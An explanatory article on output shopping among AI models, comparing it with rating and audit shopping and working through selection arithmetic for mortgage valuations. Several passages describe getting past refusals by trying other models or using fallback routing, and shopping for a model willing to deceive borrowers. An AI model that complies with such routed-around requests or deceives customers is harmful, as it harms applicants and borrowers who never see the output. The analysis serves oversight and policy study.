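# Can deployers shop among AI models for the outputs they want, and what would stop it

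## What does it mean to shop for an output?

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) do not train their own models. They pay for access to another company's model, or download one, and build it into a product or a decision. Several companies sell models that do much the same work, so a customer can send the same request to each and keep the answer it likes best. Shopping means trying or comparing several suppliers and keeping the one whose verdict or behaviour suits the buyer. The practice is older than AI. Bond issuers have chosen among credit rating agencies, and companies among auditors, for decades.

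A provider is the company that trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it. A deployer is the company, agency or person that uses the model in its own product or decisions. A relying party is someone, such as a customer, borrower, patient, investor or regulator, who acts on an output or is affected by it but did not choose the model.

Suppose a mortgage lender will lend up to 80% of a home's value. It needs an estimate of each home's value, so it tests five models from five providers and keeps the one that gives the highest estimates. Higher estimates mean larger loans and fewer deals that fall through. The lender is the deployer. The relying parties are the borrower, who may take on more debt than selling the house would repay, and the investors who later buy the loan and are never told about the other four models.

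The example is close to existing practice. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) reports that general-purpose language models can produce usable house-price estimates, though they are no more accurate than standard machine-learning models. Mortgage lenders have long used specialised programs called automated valuation models. In the 2010 *Interagency Appraisal and Evaluation Guidelines*, the Federal Reserve and four other US banking agencies told lenders to adopt controls against "value shopping" whenever they run more than one such program on the same property. According to a la mode's *AVMs owners estimate of value under federal banking regulator scrutiny*, some vendors advertised "cascading" programs, which fetch several values so that the loan originator can pick the "best".

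### What a deployer may shop for

A valuation is a judgment that has a right answer, at least roughly, and investors rely on it as evidence of that answer. Many other outputs are judgments of this kind, and models differ on them. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test in which ten models judged whether AI systems complied with the European Union's AI Act, some models tended to give higher compliance scores than human experts. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) found in *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* that models given identical instructions identified different aims in the same policy documents.

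A deployer may instead shop for a model that will do a task others refuse. In a refusal, the model itself or a separate filter declines all or part of a request. Suppose the lender wants to guess applicants' religion from their names so that its marketing can skip some of them. If four models refuse and the fifth complies, the lender gets work that the other four would not do, rather than a more flattering estimate. The harm falls on applicants, who never see the output.

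It may also shop for willingness to mislead its own customers. The lender puts a chat assistant on its website and instructs it to tell borrowers that no cheaper loan is available when one is. Many providers have an honesty norm, a rule that their model must not deceive people even when the deployer would profit. A model that follows this norm will decline the instruction or tell the borrower the truth. Declining is a refusal, so this case overlaps with shopping for willingness, but the deployer's usual defence is much weaker. A deployer can fairly complain of many refusals that the model is too cautious and that nobody would have been harmed. That is hard to argue when the refusal protects the borrower who is asking, who would pay more for the loan if deceived.

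### Shopping, catering and legitimate choice

The vocabulary comes from research on credit ratings. *Rating Shopping or Catering* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) distinguishes two explanations for overly generous ratings. In shopping, every agency keeps to its standards and issues unbiased ratings, but inflation results because issuers collect several and use the most favourable. In catering, an agency loosens its own standards to win or keep customers who could go elsewhere, so agencies feel this pressure only where issuers can shop.

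For AI models, the difference between shopping and catering is whether the provider changes its model to keep customers. If a lender picks the highest of five honest valuations, it is shopping, and no provider has done anything wrong. If a provider notices that lenders are leaving for more generous rivals and adjusts its next model upwards, it is catering. Griffin and colleagues point out that pure shopping becomes harmless once investors know how many ratings an issuer solicited, because they can then discount the one they see. Disclosure does much less against catering, because if all five providers have drifted upwards together, an investor who sees every valuation will find them in close agreement.

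Neither word covers every search among suppliers. The CFPB's *§ 1026.42 Valuation independence*, a mortgage rule of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, permits a lender to obtain several valuations of a home in order "to select the most reliable valuation", but forbids it to exclude a valuer from future work because a valuation fell short of a preset threshold. The rule thus distinguishes lenders who select for reliability from those who select for a high enough figure, even though both gather several opinions.

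However, the rule's definition of a valuation excludes any estimate that an automated system produces alone, so a lender that drops a model because its estimate is low does not breach the rule. Six US agencies set separate requirements for these systems in *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024), which took effect in October 2025. Lenders that use the systems in credit decisions must have policies designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, seek to avoid conflicts of interest, and test random samples. The agencies largely let each lender design those policies.

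For an outsider, the best sign that a deployer is choosing honestly rather than shopping is a criterion that the deployer fixed before it saw the answers and that does not depend on which answer is convenient. The agencies ask for this in the 2010 guidelines: lenders should set minimum performance standards before they validate a model, and compare its estimates with actual sale prices that could not yet have been available to the model. A lender that keeps the model with the smallest errors on that test has chosen the more accurate supplier, even if that model also gives the highest estimates. A deployer that honestly wants a second opinion also keeps all the answers. *Opinion Fuzzing*, for example, proposes putting a question to many models many times to see the whole spread of answers.

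Reasonable switching is harder to identify when models refuse requests. The lender's fraud team might ask what forged payslips look like so that staff can spot them, and four models might decline. Switching to a fifth would then be a reasonable response to over-caution, but the record of requests would show the same pattern as in the religion case: four refusals, a switch, and an answer. Only the content of the request and its effect on other people distinguish the two cases.

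A deployer can also pass off shopping as honest disagreement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission defines opinion shopping in auditing as a search for an auditor who will support a treatment that helps a company meet its reporting objectives, "even though that treatment might frustrate reliable reporting". *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors* adds that accounting estimates are subjective enough for well-meaning managers and auditors to differ, which gives a manager a respectable reason for changing auditor. House valuations are also subjective, so the lender can always say that it found the other four models too conservative, and sometimes it will be right.

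### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose each model's valuations are right on average, with normally distributed errors (a bell curve) and a standard deviation of 5% of the home's value. About two thirds of estimates then fall within 5% of the truth. A lender that uses one model overvalues some homes and undervalues others, and over many loans these errors cancel. If the lender instead runs five models on each home and keeps the highest figure, the errors no longer cancel.

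The highest of five independent draws lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. No explicit formula covers every number of draws, but Teichroew published precise values for up to 20 draws in 1956, as *Optimizing for Rotisserie Fantasy Basketball* (2025) notes. With a standard deviation of 5%, the selected valuation is on average about 5.8% too high.

Real models share training data and methods, so their errors will partly coincide. Let the correlation between any two models' errors be ρ. Each error then splits into a part that all five share, with a fraction ρ of the variance, and a part peculiar to the model, with the remaining 1 − ρ. The shared part moves all five estimates together and gives the lender nothing to choose between. Only the peculiar part can be exploited, and the average overvaluation becomes

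5% × √(1 − ρ) × 1.163.

At a correlation of 0.75, the square root of one minus the correlation is one half, and the overvaluation falls to about 2.9%. At 0.9 it is still 1.8%, so deployers can gain from shopping among models even when the models agree closely.

A deployer who tries several models is more likely to get past a refusal if the models refuse independently. If each of five models independently refuses a request 70% of the time, all five refuse it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so at least one accepts it 83% of the time. If all five always make the same decision, trying the other four doesn't help, and the chance of acceptance stays at 30%.

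| Models tried | Average overvaluation, independent errors | Average overvaluation, correlation 0.75 | Chance that some model accepts, independent refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 51% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 2.1% | 66% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 2.9% | 83% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.8% | 97% |
| 20 | 9.3% | 4.7% | 99.9% |

If a home worth $400,000 is overvalued by 5.8%, a loan of $320,000 becomes one of about $338,600. The lender records the loan as 80% of the home's value, when it is actually nearly 85%. Often, though, a lender only needs a valuation high enough for a particular deal, rather than the highest possible one. If the deal needs a valuation at least 5% above the true value, a single model produces one about 16% of the time. With five independent models, at least one will do so 58% of the time.

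These figures assume that the lender chooses among the models again for every home. A lender that chooses once and keeps the same model gains only from that model's general tendency to value homes too high, because luck on the test homes will not repeat. An experiment in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) gives some evidence of how much of a selected result can be luck. Seven set-ups had produced a false research finding on one model, and six of them failed to do so on the next eligible model released. Seven is a small sample, and changing the model is a harsher test than changing the home. Still, a deployer that wants a reliably lenient model has to find one with a consistent bias, which takes more testing than finding one lenient answer.

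Correlation also weakens honest uses of several models, such as averaging their valuations. Averaging five independent valuations would cut the standard deviation of the error from 5% to 2.2%, but at a correlation of 0.75 it falls only to 4.5%. A lender that averages therefore loses most of the benefit of using five models, while a lender that picks the highest valuation loses only half.

Outside housing, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between ordinary errors and selected ones. It repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and a handful of prompts for each task, then used the labels in 2,361 statistical tests of whether two groups of texts differ. A researcher who picked a reasonable model and prompt at random would have reached a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the more capable models,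 and about half the time with small ones. A researcher who could pick after seeing the results would almost always have had a wrong conclusion available. Where no real effect existed, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false one in 94.4% of cases, and where an effect was real, at least one combination hid it in 98.1%.

Part of that comes from the number of options, since 18 models with five to seven prompts each make 90 to 126 combinations, while the lender has only five. The models are also from the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones have since overtaken them. But Baumann and colleagues found that a model's accuracy explained only a small share of the variation in risk, and that tests close to the significance threshold went wrong most often. A loan that just misses its required valuation is in a similar position. Baumann and colleagues also judged manipulated analyses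 virtually undetectable after the fact.

### When shopping harms relying parties

This arithmetic does not show that shopping for outputs harms anyone. A deployer that shops for the most flattering restaurant slogan, for example, harms no one. Whether shopping harms relying parties depends on five conditions.

1. The chooser gains from a lenient answer. A lender that keeps its loans for thirty years would lose by overvaluing the collateral, and so has reason to want the truth. One that sells them within weeks has passed the loss on. Incentives inside a company matter as well: staff whose pay depends on closing loans may shop even when their employer would be better off if they did not, which is why the agencies want valuation kept apart from loan production.

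2. Suppliers differ. Dispersion, the extent to which suppliers give different answers to the same case, is what the shopper exploits. For refusals, close agreement among most suppliers is little protection, because a single model that accepts everything raises the acceptance rate to 100% whatever the other four do.

3. Discarded attempts stay hidden. An investor who knows that a valuation is the highest of five can mark it down, by 5.8% or 2.9% or whatever the correlation implies. An investor who believes it was the only one marks it down by nothing. With AI models the rejected answers may exist only in the deployer's own records, if it keeps any.

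4. Switching is cheap. The cost of another attempt decides how far down the table a deployer will go. It can fall almost to nothing with a fallback, software that sends a request to a second model when the first fails or refuses, and then no employee need ever decide to shop.

5. Errors surface late or never. Code that does not run fails the same afternoon, and the deployer who shopped for it bears the cost. An inflated valuation comes to light only if the borrower defaults and the house sells for too little, perhaps years later, when a fall in the market offers another explanation. The borrower whom the chat assistant steered away from a cheaper loan may never find out.

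The first two conditions, a motive and a difference between suppliers, are nearly indispensable because shopping is not profitable unless both hold. The other three mostly affect how much shopping happens and how long it lasts, and they can offset one another. For example, a lender may still find an expensive switch worthwhile if investors cannot see the discarded valuations and the losses are ten years away.

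## What happened when bond issuers could choose their rating agency?

A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The company, government or bank that issues it promises to repay it with interest. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely the issuer is to keep that promise. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. Their scales descend from AAA, the safest grade, in steps called notches. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are investment grade, and those rated lower are speculative, or "junk".

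A rating one notch higher can be worth a lot of money to a bond issuer. Some investors are allowed to hold only investment-grade bonds, and banks and insurers must set aside more capital against bonds with lower ratings. Some loan contracts tie the interest rate to the rating. In an example from *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), a borrower rated A+ pays 0.15 percentage points over a benchmark rate, while a borrower rated A, one notch lower, pays 0.25.

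Until the early 1970s, rating agencies charged the investors who used their ratings. Since then, bond issuers have mostly paid instead. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) notes that the switch coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which let one subscriber share ratings with everyone else. Under this "issuer-pays" arrangement, an issuer chooses and pays the agency that rates it. In 2008 S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 0.0425% of a bond's value, with a minimum of $67,500.

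### How an issuer could drop an agency

Issuers could shop for ratings most freely in structured finance. A bank pools mortgages or other debts and sells claims on the pool in layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can earn a AAA rating even when the debts in the pool are risky. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is one such security, and its pool may contain tranches of earlier deals.

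Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the bank would propose a structure to the agencies, and each agency's analysts would run it through their own model. The bank argued with the analysts, and it could tell one agency what another had indicated. If it still disliked a rating, it could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating hidden, according to Griffin and colleagues. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later called for disclosure. An agency typically received its rating fee only if the issuer published the rating, according to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010).

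In samples that the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined, 12 banks arranged 80% of subprime mortgage deals and 11 arranged 92% of the CDOs built on subprime mortgages, so a rating agency that offended one bank risked losing many future deals. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run a CDO team at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he had managed to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

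A company that issues an ordinary bond has less freedom to choose its rating agencies than the issuer of a CDO. Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays, because they can work from published accounts. A company can add a rating from Fitch, but it can't easily suppress the other two. A CDO issuer can block a rating by withholding the data an agency needs to rate the deal.

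### How honest ratings become biased

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a market in which rating agencies report honestly. Each agency's estimate of an asset is right on average but contains some error. The issuer sees the estimates and chooses which to publish. Investors then bid for the asset without accounting for the unpublished estimates.

If an asset is simple, the agencies' ratings are nearly the same. Hiding one gains the issuer very little, while publishing them all makes investors more certain of what they are buying, so they bid more. As assets become more complex, the agencies make larger errors and their ratings differ more. Past some point, the issuer does better by publishing only the highest rating. Published ratings are then too high on average, even though every agency has reported its honest view.

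Choosing the highest rating creates an upward bias, just as it does when a mortgage lender chooses among house valuations, but here the incentive to choose depends on how hard the asset is to judge. Suppose two agencies make independent errors with a standard deviation of one notch. The higher of their ratings is then 0.56 notches too high on average. If a more complex security doubles the size of the errors, the bias doubles to 1.13 notches. With these larger errors, adding a third agency raises the bias to 1.69 notches. Competition increases the bias in this model because it gives the issuer more ratings to choose from.

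The model depends on investors failing to correct for selection. It also leaves out any response from the agencies, which Bolton and colleagues added.

### When agencies can inflate too

In the model of Bolton and colleagues, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. A good investment never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The rating agency receives a private signal about whether the investment is good or bad, and the signal is right with probability e, which is between one half and one. The agency then proposes a report of "good" or "bad", and the issuer decides whether to buy and publish it.

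A fraction α of investors are trusting and take published ratings at face value. They may be fund managers whose pay hardly depends on how the bond performs. The rest are sophisticated and understand the agency's incentives. If an agency calls an investment good after receiving a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors learn that it misreported and ignore it from then on, so it loses future profits of ρ.

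No issuer will pay to publish a "bad" report, so honesty after a bad signal earns the agency nothing. Lying earns the fee, but the agency loses its future profits, ρ, if the investment defaults. The investment is truly bad with probability e, and a bad investment defaults with probability p, so the expected cost of lying is epρ. If signals are right 80% of the time and a quarter of bad investments default, a lie costs the agency on average 20% of its future profits. If only 5% of bad investments default, as might happen in a boom, the cost falls to 4%.

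An agency without competitors can charge as much as its "good" report adds to the issuer's revenue. It will inflate when

2αV₁ − V₀ > epρ.

V₁ is the price per unit that trusting investors will pay after one good report. The 2 is there because each of them buys two units. V₀ is what the issuer could have earned without any rating. Inflating ratings therefore becomes more attractive to the agency as the number of trusting investors rises, and less attractive as the agency's future profits grow.

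With two agencies, each can charge only for what its own report adds to the other's. The condition becomes 2α(V₂ − V₁) > epρ, where V₂ is the price after two good reports. A second good report convinces investors less than the first did, so a competing agency gains less from lying than a monopolist would. But it also has less to lose, because it shares future business with a rival. In this model, competition can therefore make an agency more honest or less honest.

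The reliable harm comes from shopping. Suppose again that signals are right 80% of the time and both agencies are honest. They will disagree 32% of the time, and the issuer will then publish only the good report. The two signals cancel out, so the investment is equally likely to be good or bad, but a trusting investor who sees only the good report believes there is an 80% chance that it is good. The issuer may then set a price that only trusting investors will pay, and sophisticated investors stay away from investments they would have bought at a fair price.

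If enough investors are trusting, two honest agencies therefore serve the market worse than one, despite producing more information, though they still serve it better than a monopolist that inflates its ratings. Bolton and colleagues also show that if issuers had to buy both ratings, shopping would disappear and agencies would have no incentive to inflate, because their fees would no longer depend on what they reported. The harm comes from the issuer's power to reject a report, which is more useful to the issuer when there are two agencies.

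### Fitch's entry into corporate bonds

Fitch's uneven growth across industries gave researchers something close to an experiment. Fitch had long been much smaller than Moody's and S&P, but a merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000 helped make it a credible third agency. In the median industry, it issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its average share in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but in the main transport industries it rose only from 12% to 15%.

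Becker and Milbourn used this unevenness to test whether three aspects of Moody's and S&P's ratings differed in industries where Fitch gained more market share. They controlled for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected all industries in the same year.

Firms' ratings rose by 0.19 notches on average when Fitch's market share in their industry increased by one standard deviation, about 14 percentage points. That is equivalent to a one-notch upgrade for one firm in five. After Becker and Milbourn controlled for each firm's finances and permanent characteristics, the estimate fell to about one firm in nine and became statistically weaker. The estimate for individual bonds was about one in 17. The effect was larger for firms with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

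Ratings also became less informative about bond yields, the returns that investors demand, and worse at predicting default. In one test, firms with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with an investment-grade one when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Only about 1% of the observations ended in default, so these ratios depend on a fairly small number of failures.

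Accounting ratios predicted default just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest as they did elsewhere, so the problem seems to lie with the ratings and not with defaults being harder to foresee in those industries. Shopping is also a poor explanation, because companies could rarely suppress a rating from Moody's or S&P. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition probably lowered the profit each agency could expect from future business, which gave it less reason to protect its reputation (a lower ρ in the notation of Bolton and colleagues).

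Corporate issuers could still shop in one way, by controlling the timing of ratings. Kronlund (2019), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated how favourably each agency tended to rate a particular firm's bonds, then looked at which agencies rated that firm's new ones. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that tended to favour the firm, especially when they carried only one rating. Issuers also often delayed less favourable ratings until after the sale, so a policy of rating every bond does not protect a buyer who sees the second rating only after paying.

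Kronlund found the strongest effects among complex bonds that are harder to rate, as Skreta and Veldkamp would predict. Bonds with upward-biased ratings were also more likely to default later, so the favourable agencies were not simply better informed about those firms.

### Two AAA ratings on the same CDO

CDO issuers could suppress ratings. If they were purely shopping among honest ratings, tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P should perform better than tranches with only one AAA rating. The other agency had probably declined to rate a single-AAA tranche that highly, or the issuer feared that it would.

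Griffin and colleagues tested this on 2,790 CDOs from 1997 to 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. Both agencies had rated 85% of this amount. Deals with only one of the two ratings were less likely to have an event of default, a formal notice that a deal has broken one of its own conditions. Their odds were 0.28 times those of deals with both ratings, or 0.37 times after adjusting for the risk investors perceived at the start. The gap came mainly from deals issued in 2006 and 2007. Among earlier deals, the two groups performed about equally well, or those with two ratings did slightly better.

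To find out why, Griffin and colleagues collected the agencies' own inputs for 716 deals. For the same pools of debt, the agencies' estimates of the probability of default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how strongly defaults would be correlated differed by 57%. In a common model, those differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%. Yet among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA ratings to 96% by value.

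The agencies had closed the gap by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed a AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P added about 7% to its own result. Moody's also moved towards S&P when S&P's assumptions about the debts were more lenient, though by only half as much. Such adjustments can be legitimate if analysts know something that the model leaves out. If that were the reason, deals with larger upward adjustments should have held up well, but the agencies later downgraded them more. This is much easier to explain as catering than as honest selection.

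Some evidence from structured finance does fit shopping. *Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) found that tranches rated only by S&P were more likely to be downgraded. Griffin and colleagues reply that this work covered the securities inside CDO pools, whereas theirs covered the CDOs themselves, and that its data ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. But only 11% of the deals in their own comparison had a single rating, and those deals may have been unusual. The stronger part of their case for catering is the evidence from the agencies' adjustments, which doesn't depend on that small group.

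The agencies' underlying models disagreed, but the agencies removed that disagreement from their published ratings because issuers could shop. Anyone who compared only the published ratings would have concluded that the agencies agreed and that issuers had nothing to shop for. Measuring dispersion by comparing released AI models could mislead in the same way.

Vink, Nawas and van Breemen (2019) found a related pattern in collateralised loan obligations, which are securities built from company loans. Before 2007, the more complex deals more often carried two ratings, and those deals were more likely to show signs that the agencies had matched each other's ratings.

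### Did investors see through it?

Investors noticed part of the problem. In Griffin and colleagues' data, they demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on AAA tranches when only one of the two main agencies had rated the deal, as if they suspected that the other had refused to rate it AAA. The difference was 0.04 points in the smaller set of deals with full price data. On an average AAA tranche of $547 million, that made a second rating worth about $1.5 million to the issuer, roughly three times a typical rating fee. Investors protected themselves against shopping by accepting less interest when a deal had a second AAA, but this gave issuers another reason to press for one. They did not demand extra interest for the agencies' adjustments, which they could not easily see.

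He, Qian and Strahan studied mortgage-backed securities, which are backed directly by home loans. As Griffin and colleagues summarise it, the study found that large issuers received more favourable ratings and that their securities later performed worse. Those securities also sold at higher yields, so investors were at least partly aware of the risk. Below the AAA level, yields on tranches with one rating were 7–9% higher, in relative terms, than on tranches with three.

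*Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016) compared those yields with later losses. Below AAA, tranches with a single rating lost more than those with several, and yields at issuance helped predict which single-rated tranches would lose most. Shopping alone would produce this pattern, which is the opposite of the one among AAA tranches of CDOs. Shopping and catering may both have occurred in different parts of the market, with catering strongest for the AAA ratings that issuers wanted most.

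Kronlund likewise found that investors in corporate bonds allowed for the bias in ratings. But some harm remains even when prices are correct on average. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, modelled investors who know that issuers may be hiding ratings and discount the published ones accordingly. In their model, investors cannot tell which issuers are hiding ratings, so the published ratings are a less reliable guide to individual projects and some money goes to the wrong ones.

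People who rely on AI outputs will often be even less able than bond investors to check what they are given. A bond at least has a market price, which reflects the doubts of many professional investors. A borrower who receives a house valuation from a model the lender chose has nothing comparable to check it against.

### Does competition always inflate ratings?

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) challenged Becker and Milbourn's result in the *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*. Using similar data, they found that the effect of Fitch's market share disappeared after they controlled for unobserved differences between industries and left out regulated firms. Fitch had been strong from the start in finance and utilities, where regulation may affect both a firm's rating and its choice of agency. The objection is serious because the original finding depends on comparisons between industries.

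However, Bae and colleagues themselves found in 2019 that competition lowered the quality of corporate ratings in Canada. As S&P gained share there, the smaller Canadian agency DBRS issued more favourable and less informative ratings. In *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* (2021), Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym describe both studies and conclude that researchers have not reached a consensus.

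In their own study of the ratings of 132 national governments from 2000 to 2016, the effect of competition depended on the competitor. When Fitch's share of a region rose by one standard deviation, Moody's ratings of governments there rose by 1.6 notches on average and S&P's by one notch. The increase was larger for governments that paid for their ratings, which is what we would expect from catering. But when the newcomer DBRS gained share, the three larger agencies became stricter, even though DBRS's own ratings were about 0.3 notches higher than theirs.

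Vu and colleagues suggest that the larger agencies treated Fitch as a credible rival for customers, and responded to DBRS by trying to undermine its credibility. They also found that the link between competition and ratings weakened after Europe and the United States tightened regulation from 2010. Their results suggest that competition can affect sovereign ratings, and that an established supplier may respond to a lenient competitor by advertising its own strictness, provided that its customers still value a strict reputation.

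The results of other studies are also mixed. Rabanal and Rud (2018) ran a laboratory experiment based on the theory of Bolton and colleagues and found that competition reduced the incentive to inflate ratings, because it lowered the fees agencies could earn and left fewer naive buyers. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best. But Flynn and Ghent's *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* found that in structured finance after the crisis, both the large agencies and their new competitors loosened standards to attract business.

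Who pays a rating agency seems to matter more than how many agencies there are. Competition from Egan-Jones, whose ratings investors paid for, improved S&P's corporate ratings, according to research by Han Xia that Griffin and colleagues cite. Competition from Fitch, which issuers paid, appeared to have the opposite effect in Becker and Milbourn's data. An agency that has to please issuers can offer them more generous ratings than its rivals do, whereas one that answers to investors can expose a rival's generous ratings.

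Deployers pay AI providers much as bond issuers pay rating agencies, so a provider that depends on a few large deployers may face the kind of pressure that the agencies faced from a few large banks.

### Private ratings for life insurers

Investors do not always want an accurate rating. State regulators in the United States require life insurers to hold more capital against riskier bonds. The regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), normally converts an agency's rating into a regulatory grade without doing its own analysis of the bond, so a higher rating can reduce the capital an insurer must hold. The NAIC has extended this treatment to private letter ratings, which an agency shows only to the borrower and selected investors.

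An insurer that buys a risky loan with a generous private rating can earn the loan's high yield while holding only the capital that regulators require for a safer one. The insurer then benefits from a high rating, just as the borrower does. The regulator and the policyholders rely on that rating, though the policyholders never see it and may depend on the insurer for an income decades later. Market prices offer them little protection, because these loans seldom trade and because capital requirements depend on the rating even if the yield suggests a higher risk.

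The NAIC's Securities Valuation Office, which assesses insurers' investments, compared about a hundred private ratings with its own assessments of the same securities. The private ratings were nearly three notches higher on average, and the gap was wider for smaller agencies. The average gap is far larger than any difference Becker and Milbourn measured. But only later defaults can show whether the agencies' analysts or the office's were right. We also can't tell from the comparison whether borrowers and insurers chose the most generous agencies or the agencies loosened their standards.

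The NAIC responded first by requiring insurers to file the agency's written reasoning along with a private rating, so that its analysts could examine how the agency had reached the grade. It then adopted a procedure, with a start date of January 2026, that lets the office challenge a rating if its own assessment differs by three notches or more, so a rating that is two notches too generous would still pass. The insurer can argue its case, but if it loses, it can no longer use that rating to set its capital for that security.

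## Do companies succeed in shopping for a clean audit opinion?

A publicly traded company must publish accounts every year and have them checked by an independent accounting firm, the auditor. The auditor then issues an opinion on whether the accounts give a fair picture. In a clean opinion, the auditor raises no concerns. In an unfavourable one, it may object to part of the accounts, decline to reach a view, or warn of a serious risk. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) covers 19,273 opinions on US companies from 1996 to 1998. About 7% were unfavourable, and most of those were going-concern opinions, which warn that the company may not survive the coming year.

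Managers have good reason to avoid such a warning. It can lower the share price, make it harder to raise money and lead to executives losing their bonuses or jobs. The company also pays its auditor, as issuers pay credit rating agencies, and can dismiss the auditor.

However, a company shopping for an audit opinion has less information than a bank shopping for ratings, which could see several ratings before it published any. A company normally has one auditor at a time and receives one opinion a year, so it has to guess what its current auditor and a replacement would each conclude, and decide whether to switch before the opinion comes out.

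### Why early studies found no benefit

Chow and Rice (1982) studied a random sample of US companies and found that companies changed auditors more often after an unfavourable opinion. But those that switched did not tend to pick auditors that gave fewer unfavourable opinions, and on limited evidence they were no more likely to get a clean opinion afterwards. Krishnan (1994) also found that new auditors' first opinions were generally no better than the old auditors' last ones, so opinion shopping appeared not to work.

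More recent raw figures give the same impression. *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) tabulates opinions on US companies from 2004 to 2012. After a going-concern opinion, 84% of companies that kept their auditor received another the next year, compared with 82% of those that switched. After a clean opinion, about 5% of companies that kept their auditor received a going-concern opinion the next year, compared with 11% of those that switched.

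Companies in trouble are more likely to change auditors, and also more likely to deserve a warning from any auditor. If a company's sales have collapsed since last year's audit, last year's opinion is a poor guide to what the old auditor would have concluded this year.

Suppose 100 companies had clean opinions last year and have since run into difficulty. Each now has a 30% chance of a going-concern opinion if it stays with its auditor and a 22% chance if it switches. (These figures are invented.) If all 100 switch, about 22 will receive a going-concern opinion, eight fewer than if all had stayed. A researcher who only compares each company's opinions before and after the switch will record 22 companies that did worse and none that did better, and will wrongly conclude that switching backfired.

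The early studies also left out companies that shopped for an opinion but kept their auditor. A manager who looks at the alternatives, expects them to be stricter and so keeps a lenient auditor is shopping too.

### Lennox's test

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, replaced last year's opinion with a better comparison: an estimate of the opinion each company would have received had it made the opposite decision. The method starts with a statistical model, fitted to companies that switched and companies that stayed:

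Pr(bad opinion) = Φ(γ₀ + γ₁M + γ₂X + γ₃D + γ₄DM + γ₅DX).

M is 1 if last year's opinion was bad and 0 if it was clean. X stands for the company's measured characteristics, such as profitability, debt and size. D is 1 if the company switched auditor and 0 if it stayed. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the weighted sum into a probability. The terms with D allow a new auditor to judge the same company differently from the existing one.

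Lennox then ran the fitted model twice for every company, once with D set to 0 (the company keeps its auditor) and once with D set to 1 (it switches). This estimates the chance of a bad opinion in each case, although only one of the two ever happens. Finally, Lennox tested whether companies switch more often when switching offers the lower chance, after allowing for other common causes of auditor changes.

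Four invented companies show how the comparison works:

| Company | Chance of a bad opinion if it stays | Chance if it switches | What it does | Did it take the lower chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 22% | Switches | Yes |
| B | 5% | 7% | Stays | Yes |
| C | 30% | 22% | Stays | No |
| D | 5% | 7% | Switches | No |

Company A's decision proves nothing by itself, because A may have switched to save on fees. But if, across the whole sample, 8% of companies facing A's odds switch and only 4% of those facing B's odds do, the expected opinion appears to be influencing the choice.

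Lennox found in British data from 1988 to 1994 that companies would have received bad audit opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about their auditors.

The 2002 study applied the test to 18,445 decisions by US companies to keep their auditor and 828 decisions to dismiss one. Lennox again found shopping, even though US companies, unlike British ones, had to report auditor changes publicly, which should have made it harder. New auditors were slightly stricter than incumbents towards companies whose last opinion was clean, and much more lenient towards companies whose last opinion was bad. Other things equal, the estimated differences imply that switching after a clean opinion would raise a 5% chance of a bad one to about 7%, while switching after a bad opinion would cut a 50% chance of another to about 25%.

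Lennox attributed 142 of the 828 dismissals, or 17%, to opinion shopping. Those dismissals lowered the estimated chance of a bad opinion by 18 percentage points on average, while the other 686 raised it by 1.7 points. Across all 828, the average reduction was less than two points, which is small enough to explain why earlier researchers missed it.

The 17% deserves some caution because it rests on an inference about motive. Lennox counted every dismissal that lowered the estimated chance of a bad opinion, however slightly and whatever the company's reason. The count could therefore include a board that replaced its auditor after a bad opinion because it had lost confidence in the auditor's competence. Lennox did check one rival explanation by leaving out the 163 companies that gave a reason for dismissing their auditors, most often the need for lower fees. The result barely changed.

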